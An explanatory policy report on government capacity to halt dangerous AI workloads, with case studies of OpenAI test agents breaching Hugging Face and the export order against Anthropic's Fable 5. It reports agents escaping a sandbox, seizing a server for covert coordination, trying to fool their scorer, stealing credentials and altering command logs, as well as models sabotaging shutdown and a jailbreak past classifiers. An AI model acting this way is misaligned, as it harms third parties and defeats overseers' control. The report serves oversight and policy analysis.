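# Can governments stop a dangerous AI system in an emergency?

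## What it takes to stop an AI workload

Modern AI models run on specialised chips, most of which sit in large data centers. Training or running a model is a computing job, also called a workload. To stop a model it judged dangerous, a government would need people with access to the particular machines running that job to halt it. Lawmakers often call the means of doing so a "kill switch". In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, and the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the metaphor is misleading because a halt requires more than a device. It also requires somebody with the authority to order it, evidence good enough to act on, and some agreement about whose reading of the evidence counts. This section begins with the engineering, which limits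 what any order could achieve.

### Training, running and copying a model

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of chips process text, images and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's output. A training run for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) usually lasts weeks or months. Hardware often fails in that time, so engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Training can resume from a checkpoint on the same chips or on others. Running the finished model is called inference. A company loads the weights onto chips, and the model answers questions, writes code or, if software gives it the tools, acts on other computers.

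If a government orders a company to stop a training run two months in and the company complies, the last checkpoint stays in storage. It is already a working model, perhaps not far short of the one the company meant to build. There will be other copies too, because developers normally train a frontier model as many simultaneous copies on different chips and save numerous checkpoints, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. The weights of the leading openly released models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Officials could tell the company to delete everything, but Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, so a company that had erased every copy might have no way to prove it.

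Running a model, known as inference, also takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips usually used for AI) to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. A government that wants to halt training therefore has to reach a small number of enormous sites, while halting inference may require reaching any room with a few good chips and a copy of the model's weights. Serving a model to millions of people still takes a great deal of computing power, as Heim, Fist and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A state could therefore take a popular service offline by shutting a few big sites, but this would not stop someone who has the weights and needs to run only one copy.

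*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats restricting training, restricting inference and restricting post-training (the adjustments made after the main training run) as separate capacities. Which of these a government needs depends on how late it acts, because limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists.

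### Where a state can act

A state can intervene at six points: the developer's own controls, the cloud account, the data center, the electricity supply, the network and the chip. Interventions further from the developer's own systems depend less on the developer's goodwill, but they generally also switch off more than the state intended.

The developer has the most precise controls. Its engineers can end a training job, withdraw a model from the public, or cut off one customer without affecting the others. They can also act on the ordinary software around a model. A model only produces output, and a separate program turns that output into a sent email or a deleted file. Perez observes that conventional measures, such as revoking this program's passwords, closing its accounts, or cutting its connection, will stop it whatever the model produces.

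Instructing the model to stop is much weaker. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, and explicit instructions to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent the sabotage. Those tests were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios that Perez also cites, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer faults, at roughly 16%. Even 16% is far too high for an emergency measure, so the control has to be somewhere the model cannot alter it. An instruction also reaches only the copies that the developer runs.

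Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, and the provider can suspend the account. That stops everything the customer runs with that provider, including both training and inference. Heim and colleagues think providers could be more selective. From billing records and basic data on hardware use, a provider can probably tell a large training run from inference and estimate how much computing power it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot check what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Some leading developers run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company, so the company that would have to stop the workload is the developer itself or a close business partner.

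The data center's operator can switch off a machine, a cluster or the whole building, whoever the customer is. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to controls at this level and consider shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the AI system stays inside data centers. A shutdown may also stop the workloads of other customers in the same building.

A utility or grid operator can cut a data center's electricity without the cooperation of anyone inside, although backup generators may keep the chips running for a while. Blacking out a region is much more drastic than disconnecting one site. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides responses into three classes by severity. The mildest class covers measures confined to a single facility, and the next covers shutting down particular clusters or cloud regions and disrupting networks. Widespread power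 shutdown falls in the most severe class because the loss of medical care, food and water could affect billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects the jump from the mildest class to the next to be abrupt, because an incident that has spread beyond one data center will probably not stop at two or three.

Network operators, from a data center's own staff to internet service providers, can cut its external connections. A model there can then no longer serve users, attack outside machines or send its weights elsewhere. The chips keep computing, though, so a training run inside one building could continue.

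The remaining place to stop a workload is the chip itself. A manufacturer could in principle build in a mechanism that disables the chip unless it receives a valid authorisation, and this would work wherever the chip was taken. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware mechanisms of this kind their lowest readiness grade, which they reserve for technology that has no working prototype.

### The response chain

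None of these controls helps unless somebody uses it in time. Between a dangerous event and a confirmed halt lie six steps, which together make up the response chain: people have to detect the event, attribute it to a particular system and operator, notify those able to act, decide on a halt, execute it, and verify that the workload has stopped. A halt succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{attribute}} + t_{\text{notify}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{execute}} + t_{\text{verify}} < T_{\text{irreversible}}$$

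where the clock starts with the event and $T_{\text{irreversible}}$ is the time after which nobody can undo the harm.

The time available to stop an AI workload depends on the danger. If a training run is heading towards a dangerous model, there may be weeks to stop it. If the danger is that the model's weights leave the building, intervention has to come before a complete copy reaches someone else's machine. At full speed, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a one-terabyte file in under fifteen minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that even fairly limited systems can create hard control problems if companies deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions. In each case, people have to recognise the danger while intervention still works.

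Current methods for detecting a dangerous AI system are weak. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on which warning signs to look for. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Containment may also fail if a system is detected only after it has gained control of significant resources.

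Attribution means finding the physical hardware, for instance by tracing an internet address. Defenders can take some measures before attribution. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, blocked an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing where it came from. But blocking an attack at the victim's end does not stop the workload behind it, which can keep running until somebody finds the machines.

Developers now face some legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure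 and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A company can report sooner, but if it takes the full 24 hours, a theft of model weights might be complete hours before the report arrives. Reporting an incident also doesn't ensure a response. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency preparedness, notes that no US federal plan governs what happens after a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

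Officials need to know when to act, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. China has made some progress. Zhang and colleagues describe official guidelines there for generative AI services that sort incidents into four levels of severity. Officials can also save time by deciding in advance what should trigger a shutdown. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for AI, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading in a rapid fall and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when it leaves its safe range. They would trip automatically, which matters because some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide what to do. The drawback is false alarms, and Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for the widest infrastructure shutdowns.

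Whether the main obstacle to stopping an AI system is a lack of legal authority or of technical means depends on the case. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, mostly nobody had clear legal authority to intervene in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, while cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents mostly lacked the technical means. Because these are everyday harms coded by language models, they are at best a rough guide to a national emergency, but they suggest that a new law alone would not be enough to stop autonomous agents.

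Execution can be quick if the controls already exist. Verification is slower, and it counts toward the total time needed to stop a workload because, if the check finds a second copy still running, the chain starts again at attribution with less time left. Gruetzemacher adds that responders must also start over if they lift containment before removing the threat.

### Who receives the order

When the developer is willing to comply, the state needs little more than a lawful order and a way to contact the developer. The developer's engineers can then carry out the order with their own precise controls. Difficulties come mainly from what the order asks for. In June 2026, the US government told the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

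An unwilling company can go to court, dispute the evidence (much of which it holds) or stall, and every day of argument adds to the time it takes to stop the workload. The state then has to work around the developer, through the cloud provider, the data center's operator or the utility, and it needs legal power over each of them. It must also keep the job from restarting somewhere else. Barnett notes that extracting weights from secure hardware would be much easier for a developer than for an outsider. If the company keeps its checkpoints, cutting off its chips may therefore stop the job only until the company finds new chips.

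An order is useless against a system that no one controls, because there is nobody to obey it. Researchers call this loss of control, and attribution becomes the hardest step. Barnett and colleagues describe a lucky case, in which the system has spread to a few data centers that authorities easily find and shut off, and an unlucky one, in which many copies run on home computers or on a network of hijacked machines. For the unlucky case, they propose research into electromagnetic weapons, pervasive cyber weapons and shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but they do not claim that any of these would work. Governments have little practice with such emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants, playing senior US national security officials, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue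 AI agents.

One of these problems can turn into another during an incident. If a model has already copied itself to outside machines, its developer may obey a shutdown order within minutes, but the outside copy will keep running.

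## The Hugging Face attack and the time available to respond

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company didn't know about the attack for nine days. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) includes a timestamped chronology that can be used to calculate how long each step of the response took.

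METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a separate account of what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the times for those steps rest largely on OpenAI's own account.

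### How the agents got out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to the public.

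Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and these account for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that a shared software server inside OpenAI would store text they wrote, and they used it as a message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR, which had access to the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

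The agents reached the public internet on July 8 through the shared server. They then collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. At 04:38 UTC on July 11 they extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's production machines, and 26 minutes later working credentials for the company's own systems were on the message board. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several clusters of servers.

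The damage was limited. According to Hugging Face's findings, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The agents also downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code, starting at about 00:50 on July 13. A company cannot recall copied code the way it can cancel stolen credentials, so $T_{\text{irreversible}}$ for that loss was about 44 hours from the first break-in.

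### Warnings before July 11

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the shared server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the server out, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI's later investigation found that the agents had taken control on June 26.

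This time OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, brought up a rebuilt server with tighter rules and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. They had closed one route out of the sandbox, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a shared server. A government that ordered a halt would face the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide when the workload could safely restart.

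### How long each step took

Times in the table are measured from the first extraction of data from Hugging Face, at 04:38 UTC on July 11. The steps did not happen in the order listed in the response chain.

| Step | What happened | When (UTC) | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect (victim) | Hugging Face found the intrusion and cut off access | Probably July 13 | 2 to 3 days |
| Notify | Hugging Face reported an attack of unknown origin to law enforcement | By July 16 | Under 6 days |
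| Detect (operator) | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert | July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Decide and execute | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs | July 19, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
| Attribute | The two companies matched the stolen credentials | July 20 | About 9 days |
| Verify | OpenAI reported the model family shut down, then found another checkpoint | July 23 and July 29 | 12 and 18 days |

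Hugging Face, the victim, reacted much faster than the operator. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and METR notes that it cut off access on July 13. The only published figure for its detection time, about three days, comes from Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* and roughly fits those dates. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

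Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours, work that it says would usually take days. It still could not tell whose model was behind the attack.

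On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data, but it wasn't looking for the source. Its alert two days later was about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which nobody had yet connected with Hugging Face. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first halted runs, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine outside their container.

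OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by accident. While cleaning up on July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this exchange from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, but OpenAI does not say when. If Hugging Face already had the name on July 17, the two companies could have solved the case then by sharing their findings.

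### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

By then the attack had already weakened. METR found that a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped running around the start of July 12. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face's defences may therefore not account for the whole decline, and a similar attack might not fade in the same way.

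OpenAI needed several rounds to stop the agents. Responders began ending the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked new ones the next day. They also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had carried the message board. OpenAI then shut down all workloads that used the research model's family and locked away the weights, and reported that this work was complete by July 23. On July 25 it ordered a stop to all training and inference related to the research model, and on July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family that it had missed.

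Ending a run also does not remove the credentials and programs it left behind. On July 19, agents based on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the shared server, and used them to regain administrator access. To confirm a halt, an official would have to ask about leftover credentials and programs as well as running jobs.

All this was possible because the models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. The agents had used outside machines to store files and relay commands, but OpenAI does not report any theft of the weights.

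### What governments knew and did

A government agency could have known of the attack by July 16, when Hugging Face announced that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. The company did not say when it made the report or to which agency. At that point, it could tell law enforcement that an AI system had attacked it, but not which one.

Officials probably learned where the attack came from around July 20. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed person who said that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report does not mention contact with governments, and the report describes no government order.

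Little is known about what officials did with the information. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House was monitoring the incident on July 23. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment that day. By then OpenAI had stopped the evaluation and disclosed its role.

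A government can take far longer than this to learn of a break-in, even when an agent enters the government's own system. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days later. The agent opened the files 23 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a prompt warning would have given officials a reason to question OpenAI about its agents while there was still time to prevent the larger attack.

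Other late notices followed. On September 25, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Some of the websites involved were government sites. MeriTalk cites press reports that the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. OpenAI was still reviewing past activity and sending notices.

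### What an off-switch could have changed

During the attack, the US government would not have known which AI workload to halt, even if it had had the legal power and the technical means to halt any workload in the country within minutes. Hugging Face could not say whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly released model running on private machines. Even if the AI Kill Switch Act had been in force and had covered incidents of this kind, the government would not have known whom to send an order to.

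In theory, officials could have ordered every large developer to shut down all its AI systems. That would have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it would also have cut off services used by millions of people in response to a breach at one company. The order would not have affected an attacker running an open model on its own hardware.

A wrong guess about the source might have been dangerous too. Schneier says that if the model had been Chinese, the attack would have been an international crisis. Between July 16 and July 20, nobody investigating the attack could publicly rule out a Chinese model. A government under pressure to act in those four days might have blamed a foreign state for a test at an American company.

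A smaller power would have been more useful at that stage. Hugging Face had noted that the attacking software appeared to be built on tools for security research, so officials could have asked every company testing AI models for hacking ability to pause those tests and search its logs for connections to Hugging Face. The pause would have caused little disruption, since no customer depends on such tests. A request on July 16 would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but if OpenAI had then searched properly, it might have found the source up to four days earlier and prevented the July 19 attack on its own systems.

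After July 20 the operator was known and willing to cooperate, so an order to stop would have added little. An inspector might have helped with verification, for example by demanding a full list of the places where the research model was running. Such a list could have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI missed until July 29.

A halt could therefore have prevented the break-in only before July 11. OpenAI had the relevant evidence then, but the government had none, as far as anyone has disclosed. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on June 27, two weeks before the attack, or left it off after July 5, more than five days before. Both decisions were the company's, and a government could have made them only if someone had told it what the company's responders had found.

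### Monitoring and reporting as a remedy

The dates give some support to the idea that the law should force companies to watch their models closely and report what they find. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5. If it had reported the server's compromise within California's limit of 24 hours or New York's of 72, officials would have known by July 8 at the latest. The EU's code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and even that deadline would have fallen about nine hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

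It is much less clear that any of these rules would have applied. California's 24-hour limit applies when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which a compromised server in a test environment does not obviously pose. New York's law had not taken effect, and the EU's code is voluntary. More importantly, a company can report only what it has understood. A notice written on July 6 would probably have described a flaw in a software server that OpenAI had already taken offline and rebuilt, which would have given officials little reason to order a longer halt.

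In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have taken most of the 84 days to discover what its agent had done, or it may have found out early and waited to give notice. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would shorten only the wait between discovery and notice. Discovering incidents sooner requires better monitoring.

The main evidence on monitoring comes from OpenAI. The company has expanded its use of automated systems that read an agent's recorded reasoning and actions and flag signs of misconduct. It claims that its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after the fact and has the most to gain from it, and METR did not check it. A warning only a little over a day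 before the break-in would also have come too late for another victim, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. The agents had already begun running code in that customer's account on July 9.

An alert would not have been enough either. The June 27 alert worked, and responders linked it to the right evaluation within the company, but they let the run continue. OpenAI's new rules address that failure more directly than its new monitors do. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers. If the rules work as intended, the steps from detection to execution would take about an hour, down from five and a half hours on July 19. A regulator could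 require every developer to adopt such a rule, but someone would have to test whether staff follow it when pausing is expensive.

Evidence that a legal duty to report makes companies act faster is harder to find. The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigators, but nobody has measured the effect of doing so. The best argument for a central reporting office is that OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence needed to identify the source of the attack. An office that received reports from both might have put the parts together before July 20. It would have needed technical details from each company, such as server names and stolen credentials, because general descriptions would not have been enough to match the reports.

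Such an office would also need the capacity to read the evidence. METR's team worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents analyse them. The team caught those agents making errors and expects that it missed others. METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made the record of its commands or their results misleading. All the examples it found were small tests, and the agents showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, which is what OpenAI's new monitors read. OpenAI, however, writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

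Safety filters initially hindered METR's investigators, as they had Hugging Face. OpenAI solved the problem by giving the investigators access to GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters switched off. A government office would need to arrange similar access before an emergency, or have a capable model of its own.

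## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government made a company switch off two AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers worldwide that evening, and neither came back for two weeks. The department acted under export-control law, which the United States normally uses to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from rival states.

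Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing. It offered Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past such safeguards.

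### From a phone call to a shutoff

Anthropic gave government officials a preview of the model before its launch, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that officials knew of the June 9 release in advance and did not object.

The events that led to the order began at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to sources familiar with Amazon. But a source told Politico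 that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026).

On Friday morning Bessent met with White House cyber director Sean Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials to decide what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

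The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Officials say they spent hours asking the company to pull the model and described the export controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that in a call at 1 pm Eastern Time, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not explain the threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the safeguards in three calls with officials and did not withdraw the models. The deadline passed at 2:30, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived almost three hours later.

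| When (Eastern Time) | Event | Time from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak | About a day before |
| June 12, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | 4 hours 20 minutes before |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives | 0 |
| June 12, 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes after |
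| June 12, about 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About 4 hours 40 minutes after |
| June 26 | A second letter readmits trusted partners to Mythos 5 | 14 days after |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | 18 days after |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 days after |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter. IsDown's outage log, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), lists the company's notice at 00:50 UTC on June 13, or 8:50 pm on June 12 in Washington. Axios reported that access was lost at about 10 pm. Anthropic therefore took roughly three and a half to five hours to comply.

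The government deliberated for about a day, counting from Jassy's call. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so somebody had probably already chosen the legal tool by Friday. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own view of the risks. He also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the letter (S&P Global, 2026).

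A day of argument and an evening of work may be fast enough when the danger is customers misusing a model, but it would be far too slow to stop a theft of the weights, which can take just fifteen minutes.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's account, in which a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws. Anthropic said on June 12 that the trick was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

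After two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

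Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, offered some outside support after Anthropic shared Amazon's report with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of line with what they found. Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. When House members pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

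The officials' worry does not depend on the flaws being new, though. One of them told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. Someone who got all the way past Fable 5's safeguards would have access to Mythos 5, rather than the weaker model they would reach by getting past GPT-5.5's. A small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's, if it is a sign that larger gaps exist.

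Anthropic says nobody had found a broader jailbreak than Amazon's. Its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests to leave a safety margin, and Amazon's method only unblocked requests within that margin. Testers spent thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole range of hacking abilities. But the company thinks somebody will probably find one eventually, for its own models or anyone else's. A government that won't accept that possibility would have to keep every model this capable off the market.

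The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had obtained Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 Mythos users. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked it to some weeks earlier. If the concern was about particular customers, a request of that kind would have been enough. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, but Sacks denied any connection.

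### How export law reached the model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler heads, runs US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. To make a new rule, BIS usually publishes a draft and waits for comments. It can avoid the wait by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that a certain export now needs a license. The requirement applies at once. Kessler told the committee that these letters, unlike license applications, also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

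BIS had sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually name particular customers who might be involved in weapons programs. No earlier letter was as broad as the one sent to Anthropic.

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not been under any export control before, and this was the ground for treating them as controlled technology.
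- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. This was the ground for the letter itself.

Neither provision would clearly apply to a foreigner using Fable 5 in California. To cover such users, Lutnick needed the "deemed export" rule. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad.

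Lutnick then required a license for sending either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes this requirement from the letter. If using a model counts as receiving it, every answer Fable 5 gave to a foreigner after 5:21 pm was an unlicensed export. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

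The order allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have shut out users abroad, but not a French student in Boston, and one mistake could have broken the law. Because the order took effect immediately, the company had no time to build a check, so it switched the models off for everyone.

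Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost the right to use the models. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Is using a model an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case against the order. Users of Fable 5 send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the weights or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

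The order looks even weaker when compared with how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it. If a company may give a foreigner a whole working program, it is hard to see why it may not let them put questions to one.

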